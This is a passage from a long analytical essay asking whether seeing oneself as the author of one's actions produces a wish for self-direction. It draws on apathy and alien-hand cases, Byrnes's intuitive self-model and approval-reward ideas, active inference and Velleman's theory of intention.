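The two capacities may still have a lot in common. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can arise in networks that have no separate modules. A double dissociation in adults also can't show how the capacities developed. People learn to talk by hearing others, but adults who go deaf can still talk. In the same way, someone might need a sense of authorship to acquire the wish for self-direction, but not to keep it.

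A patient who had the sense of authorship but didn't care about it would contradict the claim that modelling oneself as an author includes caring about being one. A patient who cared but had lost the sense of authorship wouldn't contradict that claim, but would show that the wish for self-direction can persist after that sense is lost.

### Acting without drive

People with auto-activation deficit start almost nothing on their own but act competently when somebody prompts them. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition in 1981, and some neurologists call it athymhormia. It usually follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures help turn motives into actions. "Abulia" is a broader term for a loss of initiative, including loss that can follow damage to the medial frontal lobe.

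*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning and enjoyed gardening, reading and fine cooking. After small strokes damaged the caudate nucleus on both sides of his brain, he lost interest in all of it. "I just lack spirit, energy," he said. "I have no go." He had to force himself to get up, and ate only "by principle". He said of his other activities, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm."

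He still did some teaching and went to board meetings, though he never spoke first. His memory was intact and his intelligence high, but he did badly on a test that required him to work out rules and switch between them. At appointments he sat silently until the neurologist asked him something, then answered briefly and sensibly. Whenever the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he said he had been thinking of nothing. In more than seven years of follow-up he never complained and never seemed bored, anxious or depressed.

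The professor seems to have kept his sense of authorship. He says that *he* does things, gives his reasons, and doesn't suggest that anyone else is moving him. Another patient, Mr. M, stopped swimming in the middle of his pool and sank to the bottom, aware that he was drowning. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, he told his family afterwards, "I just didn't want to swim anymore," explaining his stillness by what he wanted, as people normally do.

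Being told what to do doesn't seem to bother these patients, and it often helps. *Empty mind* (2002), Bernard Baars's review of work by Laplane and Bruno Dubois, mentions a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. Another patient, a businessman, did almost nothing all day, but he could play high-level bridge when someone encouraged him. He found his condition surprising but not boring.

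### Knowing the value of a reward without acting on it

*Disconnecting force from money* tested whether such patients fail to notice rewards or fail to act on them. It compared thirteen people with auto-activation deficit and thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. The two groups did equally well when told how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In another task, a harder squeeze won more of the money on offer. Sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, responded to the sums similarly in both groups, but only the people with Parkinson's disease adjusted their grip to the amount at stake. The people with auto-activation deficit apparently registered the value of the money without turning it into effort.

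*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in another part of the basal ganglia. He had lost his job and then failed to claim unemployment benefit. He had once been passionate about music, but never set up his music system after moving home because he "couldn't be bothered". He knew he had changed but showed little concern.

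KD and nineteen healthy volunteers played a game in which they had to look at a target when a traffic light turned green. The reward fell from £1.50 at the moment the light changed to about 20p after 200 milliseconds, and looking too early cost 10p. Because people need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, they could win large rewards only by guessing when the light would change. The volunteers moved their eyes just before the green light, or too soon after it to be reacting, on 42% of trials, compared with 8% for KD.

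An hour after KD took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, he began to gamble more. His early responses rose from 14% in the first hundred trials to 43% in the last hundred. A drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors worked even better, and he became more motivated and sociable. But KD is only one patient, and levodopa made no difference to LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whom Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed for three years after a heroin overdose (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019).

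LD recovered some of his drive anyway. At first he described complete mental emptiness, but only when asked. Three years later he was going shopping and choosing films, although his problems with planning and switching between rules had hardly improved. His drive therefore seems to depend on something other than general thinking ability.

### How much have these patients lost?

These patients have lost far more than a wish for self-direction. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as his favourites. In the earlier equation for choosing whether to steer, such a person places little value on the results (ΔR), the side benefits (ΔB) or steering itself (w). A patient who still wanted food, money and company but no longer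 cared who made the decisions would be more informative, but none of these cases fits that description.

Inactive people also don't always lack the desire to act. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with adynamia, who often know what they want and talk about their plans but can't get started. The man with his hands on the lawn mower may have wanted to mow the lawn. The professor is better evidence of not wanting to act, because he said he had no enthusiasm for what he did.

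Nobody measured the sense of agency in the professor, KD or LD, so we have to infer it from how they spoke and behaved. Damage to the basal ganglia might weaken it. *Altered awareness of action in Parkinson's disease* reports that people with Parkinson's, which also affects the basal ganglia, perceived a tone as closer in time to the action that caused it, as people usually do, but didn't perceive the action as closer to the tone. This is weak evidence of a problem with agency, given the doubts about what binding measures. Some clinicians define motivation itself as a feeling of "owning" one's actions and thoughts. On that definition, the professor couldn't have lost his motivation and kept his authorship, but the definition assumes the link that these cases are supposed to test.

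The apathetic patients are therefore evidence against inclusion, the view that seeing oneself as an author already involves caring about it. If that view were right, the professor should have cared at least somewhat about being the one who acted. A defender could reply that he did, since he still did things because he "ought to", or that his sense of authorship was weaker than it sounds. The cases are hardly evidence against causation, because a self-model might produce the wish for self-direction only with the help of a working reward system, and these patients' reward systems were damaged. The cases fit well with a separate source of motivation, but they would also fit almost any theory on which wanting requires the basal ganglia.

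### A hand that acts by itself

Anarchic hand is closer to the opposite pattern. People recognise the hand as theirs but feel unable to control it, though they still feel that they control their other movements. The hand's movements look purposeful, and it may follow spoken commands. Doctors often use "alien hand" or "alien limb" more broadly, to include people who feel that the limb isn't theirs.

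People have good reasons to want such a hand under control. *Alien Hand*, a review of the condition, lists hands that slapped or choked their owners or fought them for the steering wheel of a car. Some touched strangers sexually, which embarrassed the patients, who said they had not willed it. Many patients try to restrain the hand. *Case report* (Sugawara, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) describes self-restraint in a 72-year-old woman whose right hand grasped at things and handled tools compulsively. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* describes another woman, who sat on her hand to stop herself using it.

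In *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, Lewis-Smith, Wolpe and colleagues (2020) asked about these experiences more systematically, questioning thirty people with corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative brain condition that often causes alien limb. Fifteen had felt that the limb wasn't theirs, and five had felt that someone else was controlling it. Sixteen tended to hold the affected hand with the better one, and six preferred to keep it in a pocket. Holding the hand is not a clear sign of wanting control back, because people may also hold a hand that is stiff or restless, and Lewis-Smith and colleagues did not count it among the symptoms most specific to alien limb. The researchers note that patients' reactions range from frustration to not noticing the movements.

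A person has to notice a loss of control to be upset by it. Some people who are paralysed on one side of the body after a stroke are unaware that they can't move. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of one such patient, CR, who tried to move her paralysed arm when asked and after a few seconds "appeared to be satisfied with her performance". She had lost control of the arm but apparently kept her sense of agency over it.

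People who fight an anarchic hand may be objecting to what it does, since they would resist being choked by anyone. A hand that did only what its owner wanted would be a better test. *Sense of agency in health and disease* mentions a man whose hand seemed to anticipate his intentions, making movements that he then wanted to make. This resembles the hidden computer that moved the cursor where the joystick player wanted it, except that the man could tell he wasn't the one acting. If he had been willing to give something up to make those movements himself, that would be good evidence of a wish for self-direction.

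Anarchic hand also affects only a small part of a person's sense of agency. Someone who can't control one hand still feels like the author of what they say, where they walk and what the other hand does, including when it grabs the first. Their frustration is what we would expect of someone with an ordinary self-model and ordinary wants. At most, these cases count against a simple form of causation, in which the wish to control something fades as soon as the sense of agency over it does. They don't count against inclusion, under which people can still care about control they have lost, or against the wish having a separate source.

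### Two brain networks

In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, Darby, Joutsa and colleagues looked for a double dissociation in the brain. They collected 28 published cases of abulia or akinetic mutism, a severe lack of motivation to move or speak, and 50 cases of alien limb. In both groups, the damage was in many places. The researchers traced each injury onto a standard map of the brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the other regions where activity normally rises and falls with activity in the injured area.

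All 28 injuries that impaired motivation were in areas connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Of the 50 injuries that caused alien limb, 45 were in areas connected to the precuneus, further back. Injuries that caused paralysis but left the urge to move intact were in areas with weaker connections to the anterior cingulate. Injuries that caused involuntary movements for which people still felt responsible were in areas with weaker connections to the precuneus.

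This suggests that the drive to act and the sense of agency rely on partly different networks. But Darby and colleagues inferred the connections from healthy people's brains, and sorted patients by diagnosis without testing each one for both capacities, so some of the people with abulia may also have had a weaker sense of agency. In the brain stimulation studies they looked at, many of the effects were an ambiguous mixture of drive and agency. The drive they studied is also the drive to do anything at all, which people need to follow orders as well as to make their own decisions.

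### Delusions of control and depersonalisation

A delusion of control can affect much more of a person's behaviour than an anarchic hand does, but the person's wants appear to survive at least partly. For example, the patient who felt no control over the fingers picking up a pen had presumably meant to pick it up.

It is harder to say whether such people want their authorship back. Someone who believes a persecutor is moving their arm has reason to be frightened, and might be just as frightened if the persecutor only watched. Someone who believes a benevolent god is guiding them might welcome the guidance. Any distress could therefore come from how people explain the experience rather than from the loss of authorship.

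Schizophrenia can also weaken motivation. The French psychiatrists Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud coined the word "athymhormia" in 1922 to describe the disinterest and inertia of patients with what we now call schizophrenia. Because the illness can disturb both motivation and the sense of authorship, it is hard to use as evidence that one can be lost without the other. A patient who doesn't try to regain control may not mind having lost it, or may have stopped trying to do most things.

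In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their thoughts, body or actions, as if they were watching themselves or had become a robot. Unlike people with delusions of control, they know this is only how it feels. Many find it very unpleasant and want their ordinary experience back. However, psychiatrists diagnose depersonalisation disorder only if the symptoms cause significant distress or interfere with a person's life, so people who have the same experience and don't mind it may never get the diagnosis. Many patients also feel emotionally numb, which may upset them more than losing their sense of agency.

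The distress suggests that people care about feeling like the author of their actions, as well as about controlling what happens. Like anarchic hand, it is mainly evidence against the idea that people stop caring about this feeling as soon as they lose it. It is otherwise compatible with all three relations, because these people had an ordinary sense of agency for years before they lost it.

### Losing the sense of agency without minding

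Some people describe a similar detachment without distress. In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes discusses Jeffery Martin's interviews with people who reported a lasting change in their sense of self, often after extensive meditation. Some said they had no sense of agency and couldn't make decisions. They felt "as if life was simply unfolding and they were watching the process happen".

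The meditators denied authoring their actions, yet many were energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. Byrnes concludes that people's motives depend much less on their self-model than we tend to assume, because a goal can be attractive whether or not a person thinks of a self as pursuing it. Unlike the meditators, the professor talked about his actions in the ordinary way, but he wanted almost nothing.

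Byrnes makes a similar argument about hypnosis and inner voices. He thinks people obey a hypnotist for much the same reasons they follow anyone they admire and trust. He compares a person who reliably obeys a voice, and so may look like a slave to it, to someone who thinks "this sucks, I'm leaving" and then leaves. In his view, ordinary motives and emotions shape the voice in both cases. This may explain why some people follow their voices without feeling oppressed, though many others find theirs frightening.

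Flow, or complete absorption in an activity, is a weaker example. Byrnes suggests that people in flow lose track of time partly because they stop having thoughts about themselves. But a climber who isn't thinking "I am climbing" may still have the low-level feeling of agency, and people often describe flow as a state of unusually good control. People in flow stop making the explicit judgement "I did that", which most people rarely make anyway.

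The same may be true of the meditators. Someone who types a book has to predict and correct thousands of finger movements, so their motor system must still distinguish its own actions from other events. They may have lost only the belief in a self that decides, or the habit of describing their actions that way. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that expectations can shape reports of agency. This is a particular problem with hypnosis, where the hypnotist may tell people that their arm will rise by itself, and with traditions that teach meditators to see the self as an illusion.

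If we accept the reports, they are strong evidence that people can want things without seeing themselves as authors, but weaker evidence about self-direction. Tenure gives academics more freedom to choose their work, but also a salary and status, and Byrnes doesn't discuss whether any of the meditators would have minded a department head making their decisions for them. People who volunteer for hypnosis have agreed to follow instructions for a while, so they may endorse being directed without having lost the wish for independence.

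The meditators' calm counts slightly against the view that caring about authorship has a source separate from the self-model. A separate drive to feel like an author should survive a change in the self-model and leave people frustrated when the feeling disappears. If the caring is part of the self-model, or continues to depend on it, it should fade along with the feeling, which is roughly what the meditators describe. But a separate drive for actual self-direction would not have been frustrated, because the meditators' own motives still determined what they did and nobody else had taken over.

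Their ambitions may also predate the loss of their sense of agency. A scholar who has wanted tenure for ten years has colleagues, deadlines and habits that keep the work going, and may not need to form the ambition again after the loss. Because everyone described here grew up with a sense of agency, these cases can't rule out that it causes the wish for self-direction during development. Ruling that out would require someone who had never had a sense of agency.

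## How can a concept of oneself change what one wants?

If a sense of agency helps produce the wish for self-direction, something must turn a belief about oneself into a motive. Byrnes describes one way this could happen in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a series of eight blog posts (2024, revised 2026). He thinks self-models matter little to motivation, with one exception, and the wish for self-direction may be an example of that exception.

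### The self that seems to decide

Byrnes begins *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* with the claim that the cortex is always learning to predict what comes next. A rock in the hand soon stops being surprising. Static on a television screen is unpredictable in detail, but the details don't matter, so people ignore them. But a live mouse's movements hold people's attention and keep surprising them. Byrnes proposes that the brain treats this unpredictability as a property of the mouse itself, a kind of life force.

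People can often predict where an animal or person will end up without predicting how they will get there. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't foresee each movement of the hand, but expects the cup to reach the mouth. Byrnes thinks the everyday idea of "wanting" is based on this pattern of surprising actions with a predictable result.

The brain also learns to predict its own thoughts, which show the same pattern. When an appealing idea comes to mind, plans for achieving it follow. The plans are surprising, but they tend towards the same result, so the brain comes to represent something inside itself that wants the result and makes the plans. Byrnes calls this concept the "Active Self". It is closer than the comparator to the kind of authorship involved in wanting self-direction, because it represents whatever chooses the goal, while the comparator only checks movements against predictions.

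Byrnes doesn't think the Active Self exists as people imagine it, because they imagine an uncaused cause. He thinks it is one learned concept among many, like "Taylor Swift" or "lithium ion battery", with no special role in how the brain produces motivation. One commenter objected that something can be explained in simpler terms and still be real, as an aeroplane wing is real even though it is made of atoms. "I want milk" could still be a rough but true description of what a brain is doing. Byrnes's account of motivation doesn't depend on who is right about this.

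Some people don't recognise the concept in themselves. A reader called Linda was astonished by Byrnes's description and assumed it was a metaphor. Another, Dawn, looked for the Active Self in the moment between ranking the options and acting on the best one, and usually found nothing. Byrnes replied that anyone who believes in willpower must have some idea of what exerts it. But he deleted the paragraph that had surprised Linda, and in January 2026 he dropped his original term, "homunculus", saying he had underestimated how much people's self-concepts vary. His description relies heavily on introspection, so this disagreement weakens it.

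### From a thought to "I want"

In Byrnes's account, motivation comes from the valence of thoughts. The brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence. An appealing idea therefore stays in mind long enough for the person to start planning, and if they come up with a good plan, they act on it.

Suppose that someone in bed is thinking about getting up. Call the thought of getting up X. The self-reflective thought S(X) is "myself getting up", in which the person is part of the picture. X and S(X) can differ in valence because they bring different things to mind. X may bring up the cold floor, while S(X) may bring up a promise to be on time. A deliberate action typically starts with S(X), and X follows a fraction of a second later. If S(X) is positive, it raises the valence of X, but not always by enough. Byrnes's examples show how the two can combine:

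| "Myself doing X" | X | What happens | How the person might describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | They get out of bed | "I decided to get up" |
| Positive | Negative | They can't step into an ice-cold shower | "I really meant to, but I couldn't" |
| Negative | Positive | They smoke while trying to quit | "I wasn't myself for a moment" |

The idea that "I" want something forms last, after thoughts like "myself getting up" already regularly have positive valence. People explain this valence by supposing that the Active Self wants to get up, but the valence would lead to the same planning and action without that explanation. That would account for how the meditators could keep their ambitions.

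S(X) still affects what people can plan. Long and clever plans usually involve managing one's own mind, for example by promising oneself a coffee for reaching the station early. Such plans keep bringing S(X) to mind, and if its valence is negative, the planning tends to stop. A smoker who has resolved to quit may take a cigarette from their father's bag on impulse, but will find it harder to plan carefully how to break that resolution. By the same reasoning, people would rarely work for years towards independence unless they liked the thought of themselves being independent.

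### What comes to mind together

Byrnes makes an exception to his general rule in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, which is that a self-model can change which thoughts come to mind together. His example is someone who wants to drive to the beach until the idea of the beach brings up the idea of sitting in traffic. A self-model can create or remove associations like this. A person with dissociative identity disorder, who experiences more than one self, might make a promise as one self and forget to keep it as another. The two selves may have the same values, but the thought that would have motivated the person to keep the promise doesn't come up.

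Byrnes gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea:

total valence = v + q·a

Here v is the valence of the original thought, a is the valence of the associated thought, and q is the probability that the associated thought comes to mind. If the beach has a valence of +5 and the traffic, which always comes to mind, has a valence of −8, the total is −3 and the person stays at home. If the traffic comes to mind only half the time, the average total is +1. A self-model can change q, but a has to come from somewhere else.

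Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suspects that self-models have more influence than this. In *Practically-A-Book Review*, he argues that people who believe a hypnotist is controlling them expect to obey, which makes them slightly more likely to do so. They can also do a silly dance on stage without losing their dignity, because the hypnotist seems to be responsible. The second effect fits Byrnes's exception, since "myself dancing" no longer brings up "myself looking foolish". The first works differently, because a belief about oneself makes itself true. Alexander's case for both rests on plausibility, and he doesn't cite an experiment that separates them.

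### An errand, chosen or ordered

Suppose a woman notices the milk has run out and reaches for her coat to go to the shop. In another version, her flatmate says "Go and get some milk" just as she reaches for it. She takes the same walk and buys the same milk in both versions, but her thought about herself changes from "I chose this" to "I was made to".

People may make this distinction because of how they explain actions in general. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from May 2026, that people trace an action back until they reach somebody's free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people see Bob as the real source of the action. The woman was ordered rather than tricked, so she still has to decide whether to obey, but her flatmate is now a plausible starting point for the trip.

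Suppose that the trip itself is worth +3 to her. Let c be the valence of "I chose this", m the valence of "I was made to", and q the probability that the relevant thought comes to mind. Then:

- chosen errand = 3 + qc
- ordered errand = 3 + qm
- difference = q(c − m)

Because the results are the same either way, this difference corresponds to w, the strength of the wish for self-direction in the earlier equation. If c and m are both zero, the woman knows who decided but doesn't mind. If c is 1, m is −4 and the thought always comes to mind, the errand is worth 4 when she chooses it and −1 when her flatmate orders it, so she doesn't go when ordered to, even though she still wants milk. If she had no concept of herself as someone who decides, neither thought could come to mind, so q would be zero and she would be indifferent again. In this model, the wish needs both a self-model and a source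 of valence.

There are several possible sources:

- **Past results.** Her own choices may have turned out better than other people's orders, or orders may have come with scolding. She could then dislike an order even when it is harmless.
- **A drive for control or freedom.** People might be born with something like White's motive to have effects, de Charms's striving to be the origin of one's behaviour, or Panksepp's anger at restraint.
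- **Social rank.** In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposes innate drives to feel liked and to feel feared, both of which can make people want to lead. Taking an order may feel like letting the other person lead.
- **Approval.** She may imagine what others would think of her for deciding or for obeying.

Being directed can also have positive valence. If the woman admires her flatmate, she may feel flattered to be asked. One commenter on Byrnes's series suggested that some people enjoy submitting to a trusted partner because they no longer have to plan, take responsibility or compete for admiration. These people presumably have ordinary self-models, but for a while they prefer not to be in charge.

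Resentment seems to be a problem for this account. If the brain drops thoughts with negative valence, the woman should soon forget about the order, but people can brood over such things for hours. A commenter raised the same problem about worrying. Byrnes answered that feelings such as anxiety and anger hold people's attention involuntarily, so their thoughts keep returning to the feeling.

### Approval and pride

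Byrnes has developed the approval explanation further than the others. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he proposes that the brain has an innate "approval reward", which makes people feel good when someone they like or admire feels good about them or what they are doing, and bad when that person disapproves. Just imagining the person's reaction produces a weaker version of the same feeling. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if many people imagined such reactions 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks the pleasure of imagined approval is part of what we call pride.

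Thinking about oneself easily leads to thinking about how one looks to others, so their approval influences S(X) more than X. Byrnes imagines someone who is drawn both to reading in bed and to walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, the person will probably see the walk as what they really want and the book as a bad habit. With bookish friends, it would probably be the other way round.

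Approval reward also helps with an objection to Byrnes's earlier posts. A commenter pointed out that the valence of S(X) and what the Active Self wants seemed to depend on each other. That circular account couldn't explain why people usually identify with their more admirable motives. Approval reward could explain it, because it gives S(X) a valence that doesn't depend on what the Active Self wants.

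The same reasoning applies to the errand. If the woman's friends admire people who make up their own minds, she will feel a little proud when she thinks she chose the errand and a little ashamed when she thinks she was made to do it. If she lived among nuns who admired obedience, the feelings might be reversed.

Wanting approval could also make people care about authorship, because others usually admire someone for a good deed only if they think it was that person's doing. By giving the order first, the flatmate takes some of the credit, which may be why it is so annoying to be told to do something you were about to do anyway. When things go badly, people should instead be glad to have been following orders, because they get less of the blame. In Caspar and colleagues' experiments, women felt much less responsible for shocks they gave under orders, though this doesn't show that they preferred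 having the orders.

Approval from other people is a side benefit of choosing. An experimenter could remove it by keeping the choice secret, but imagined approval would remain. Byrnes thinks people feel some pull to follow norms even when they are sure nobody will find out, much as they can fear a giant spider they know can't escape from a sealed box. People could therefore still value choosing for themselves in a private test because they imagine others approving.

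Byrnes suggests that people who rebel in order to be authentic are almost always following a norm they picked up elsewhere, and that being "unique and authentic" may have become such a norm. This is the closest he comes to saying that approval reward makes people want self-direction, and he does not draw that conclusion. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he adds that people can become more "agentic", or readier to pursue unorthodox plans, if they learn that others will approve. But there he mainly uses approval reward to explain why people find helpfulness, deference and accepting correction natural. These ideas are compatible, because a drive for approval can make people either defer or take charge, depending on whom they want to impress. If Byrnes is right about the drive, human social instincts could make authorship matter to people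 even if none of those instincts is specifically about self-direction.

A commenter argued that approval reward can keep people punishing those who break norms, but can't explain how the punishing started. Likewise, nobody could take pride in independence until somebody admired it. Byrnes replied that behaviour can begin for other reasons and acquire a social meaning later. In his example, a girl gets angry because her sister is pushing for sushi and she may not get pizza, and people learn from many such cases that anger shows what someone cares about. Independence might have become admirable in a similar way, if people resisted orders that would have harmed them and others came to see resistance as a sign of strength.

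### What the evidence supports

Approval reward is a conjecture. Byrnes attributes it to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but he says that, as far as he knows, some of the neuron groups it requires have not yet been discovered. Brain scans can't pick out such small groups. His theory is also still changing. In June 2026 he added a notice to an earlier post on admiration, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people to skip the post.

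There is better evidence that pride follows approval. UC Santa Barbara describes a study in which 2,085 people in 16 countries considered 25 short scenarios about traits such as generosity, skill and trustworthiness. One group rated how positively they would view a person with each trait, and another rated how proud they would feel to be that person. The ratings matched closely. Researchers at UC Santa Barbara describe pride as an internal signal of how much others would value a person for an action, which helps the person decide whether the action is worth its drawbacks. This is similar to Byrnes's proposal. But one of the traits in the study was physical attractiveness, which is largely not a person's own doing, so pride doesn't always require authorship.

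*The Pursuit of Pride*, the researchers' summary of their own experiments, connects pride to authorship more directly. People tried to pick the brightest of several squares, some of which were almost identical. The researchers rigged the feedback so that people won half the time. In comparison tasks, people won just as often, but the results seemed to depend on chance. Winning made people happier, and especially prouder, when they could attribute it to their own actions. Their pride and sense of control were also linked to how much they sought out the task they seemed to control.

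We would expect this result if pride makes authorship valuable. However, the researchers compared skill with luck rather than choosing with obeying, and their summary doesn't mention asking whether people imagined being admired. People might also have preferred the brightness task because they thought it would show them how good their eyesight was.

Byrnes thinks that sociopaths have little or no approval reward, which suggests another test. If people value authorship mainly because of pride, sociopaths should be unusually willing to hand over the joystick to a computer that plays exactly as well as they do. Finding that sociopaths often ignore orders wouldn't settle the question, because they may do so only when the orders stop them from getting something else they want.

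## Must an agent that sees itself as an author care about being one?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists have given reasons to think that an agent that sees itself as the author of its actions must care about being one. If they are right, the wish for self-direction needs no separate source. Most of them were trying to explain something else, such as morality or suffering, so the implications for self-direction aren't always obvious.

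### The Humean default

According to a view that philosophers trace to David Hume, a belief does not move anyone to act without some desire. Believing that it is raining, for example, leads people to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Velleman (2020) writes in *Self to Self* that philosophers have traditionally assumed a version of this view, in which having a reason to act includes expecting a result that one wants, and the expectation moves people by appealing to that want.

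Beliefs and desires also respond differently when they don't match the world. If the joystick player believes they are steering and then discovers that the computer is, they should drop that belief. But if they want to steer, that desire should remain and lead them to look for a way to switch the computer off. A self-model seems to work like a belief in this respect, since an accurate one would change to show that the computer had taken over.

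Anyone who thinks that authors must care about authorship therefore has to show that a self-model can motivate action the way a desire does, that every author has a suitable desire, or that acting commits people to something regardless of what they desire. The Humean view, like Byrnes's argument about the cortex, is compatible with a self-model helping to cause a new desire.

### Expecting to be the one who acts

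Active inference, the theory behind Seth's account of the bodily self, makes beliefs and desires less distinct by representing preferences as expectations. An agent that prefers the cursor to be on target assigns a high probability to seeing it there and acts to make that expectation come true.

*Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) describes the basic algorithm. The agent has a prediction model, which gives the likely results of each course of action, and a preference model, which gives the probability of each result in the futures it prefers. It predicts what would follow from each sequence of actions, or policy, and scores the policy by its "expected free energy". It then carries out the policy with the lowest score. In a common form of the theory, part of this score is the divergence between what the agent predicts it will observe and what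 it prefers to observe:

KL[q(o | policy) || p(o)] = Σ q(o | policy) ln [q(o | policy) / p(o)]

Here q is the predicted probability of an observation o if the agent follows the policy, and p is the probability of o in the preference model. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms.

Suppose that on each trial the agent observes whether the cursor is on target and who is steering. The agent and the computer hit the target equally often, so success and failure add the same cost to both policies. The agent also knows who will steer under each policy, so the remaining cost is simply −ln p, where p is the preferred probability of seeing that one steer. The table shows this cost in nats:

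| Agent's expectation that it will steer | Cost of steering | Cost of letting the computer steer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The agent in the first row can tell who is steering but doesn't care. The agent in the second row quite strongly wants to steer. If it also expects to hit the target 99% of the time, and the computer hits it 99% of the time, the agent will still prefer to steer as long as its own success rate is above about 38%. The agent in the third row prefers just as strongly to let the computer steer.

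This suggests a short argument that the connection is necessary. An agent that models itself as an author expects to see itself acting. In active inference, to expect something is to prefer it, so the agent prefers to be the one who acts.

The argument uses "expect" in two senses. The agent's self-model is part of its prediction model, but only the expectations in its preference model work as desires. The agent in the first row may be certain that it is about to steer, but its preference model still gives equal probability to both arrangements. The Humean gap between belief and desire is therefore still there, as a gap between the two models.

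A defender could try to close this gap by having the agent learn its preferences from its own past observations. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) cites work by Noor Sajid and colleagues on satisfying preferences in "reward-free learning". With a very simple learning rule, the agent could start by counting one imaginary trial in which it steered and one in which the computer did, then add each real trial to the count. After it has steered on eight trials, it expects to steer with probability 9/10. This expectation, learned from observing itself, is now also its preference, so it wants to steer, like the agent in the second row.

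However, eight trials with the computer steering would have turned it into the agent in the third row. Even the first trial could determine who steers from then on. If the agent happens to steer on that trial, its expectation of steering rises to 2/3, so steering now has a surprisal of 0.41 nats and handing over has one of 1.10. It therefore steers again, which raises the expectation further. If the computer steers first, the agent hands over every time after that. The agent's model of who is steering is equally accurate in both cases.

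The defender might answer that real agents don't have such balanced histories, because nobody else can move their muscles for them. That is a good reason to expect agents to prefer making their own movements, but someone who follows orders makes their own movements too. And in the first years of life, adults make most of a child's decisions. If children simply came to prefer what they were used to, toddlers shouldn't insist on choosing their own shoes after years of wearing whatever a parent picked out. Something besides familiarity seems to make them want to choose.

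### Making sense to oneself

The philosopher David Velleman also gives expectations a central role, but he explains why people fulfil them by adding a desire. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, he defines an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that people form because they want it to come true, and that represents itself as an expectation of this kind. The desire excludes cases like insomnia, in which someone may lie awake because they expect to, without intending to.

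Velleman thinks people want to understand what they do. They can satisfy this desire by explaining their behaviour afterwards, or by doing only what they already have an explanation for. Someone who thinks of themselves as a jazz lover can go to a jazz club partly because going would make sense for a person like that. Velleman thinks this is what it is to act for a reason.

Velleman also thinks the desire to understand their own behaviour is what makes people authors. When people look for the causes of their behaviour, they usually find things like hunger or habit. But if their desire to understand the behaviour helped to produce it, they find that the part of them looking for causes is itself one of the causes, and they rightly see the action as their own doing. If so, every author must care about making sense to themselves. This is compatible with the Humean view, because Velleman is proposing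 a desire, though one that no author can lack.

Whether people have this desire is an empirical question, and Velleman reviews the evidence at length. He begins with the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book *Self-Consistency* came out in 1945. Lecky thought that some intelligent children keep spelling badly despite years of extra lessons because they have come to see themselves as bad spellers and are being true to that image. He compared this to an honest person's refusal to steal.

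Experiments with children show something similar for more flattering self-images. In Miller, Brickman and Bolen's study, pupils who repeatedly heard that they *were* tidy dropped much less litter, and the change lasted. Pupils who heard that they *ought to be* tidy improved a little, then went back to littering as much as anyone else. Grusec and Redler persuaded eight-year-olds to give some marbles to poor children, then praised some of them for it and told others that it showed they liked helping. Both groups later gave more marbles than children who had heard neither comment, but only those told they liked helping also gave away more coloured pencils.

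The children may have just liked being thought of as tidy or helpful. Better evidence would come from people who act in line with an unflattering self-image. Aronson and Carlsmith asked people to pick out photographs of people with schizophrenia, but the photographs came from a Harvard yearbook and the scores were made up. Some people's scores showed them failing repeatedly and then suddenly doing well. When they had a chance to redo the last set, they changed more of their answers than people whose scores had been consistent, as if they preferred to go on failing. But later researchers could reproduce this result only some of the time.

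Velleman gives more weight to experiments on emotion. In one, people who had been provoked exercised vigorously and then had a chance to retaliate. Those who had to wait retaliated more strongly than those who could do so immediately. The researchers proposed that people who had just exercised knew why their hearts were pounding, while those who had waited mistook the leftover arousal for anger and acted accordingly. Few people are flattered to think of themselves as angry, so a wish to look good can't easily explain this result. But believing they are angry might simply make people angrier, without any desire to be consistent playing a part.

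Velleman calls his conclusions tentative. Even if he is right that all authors want to make sense to themselves, it doesn't follow that they want to direct themselves. A woman who sees herself as an obliging flatmate can easily understand why she went out for milk when told to. The bad speller keeps to a role that does him no good, and Velleman notes that racial and sexual stereotypes may persist in the same way when their victims come to believe them. Someone who firmly sees themselves as a follower could even resist being put in charge, because leading would be out of character.

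Orders do sometimes make behaviour harder to understand. People who press a key because an experimenter said "left" know what they are doing, but not what it is for. Velleman describes Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's theory that people look for the most comprehensive description of what they are doing, preferring "helping science" to "making marks on paper". This could give people a reason to dislike unexplained orders.

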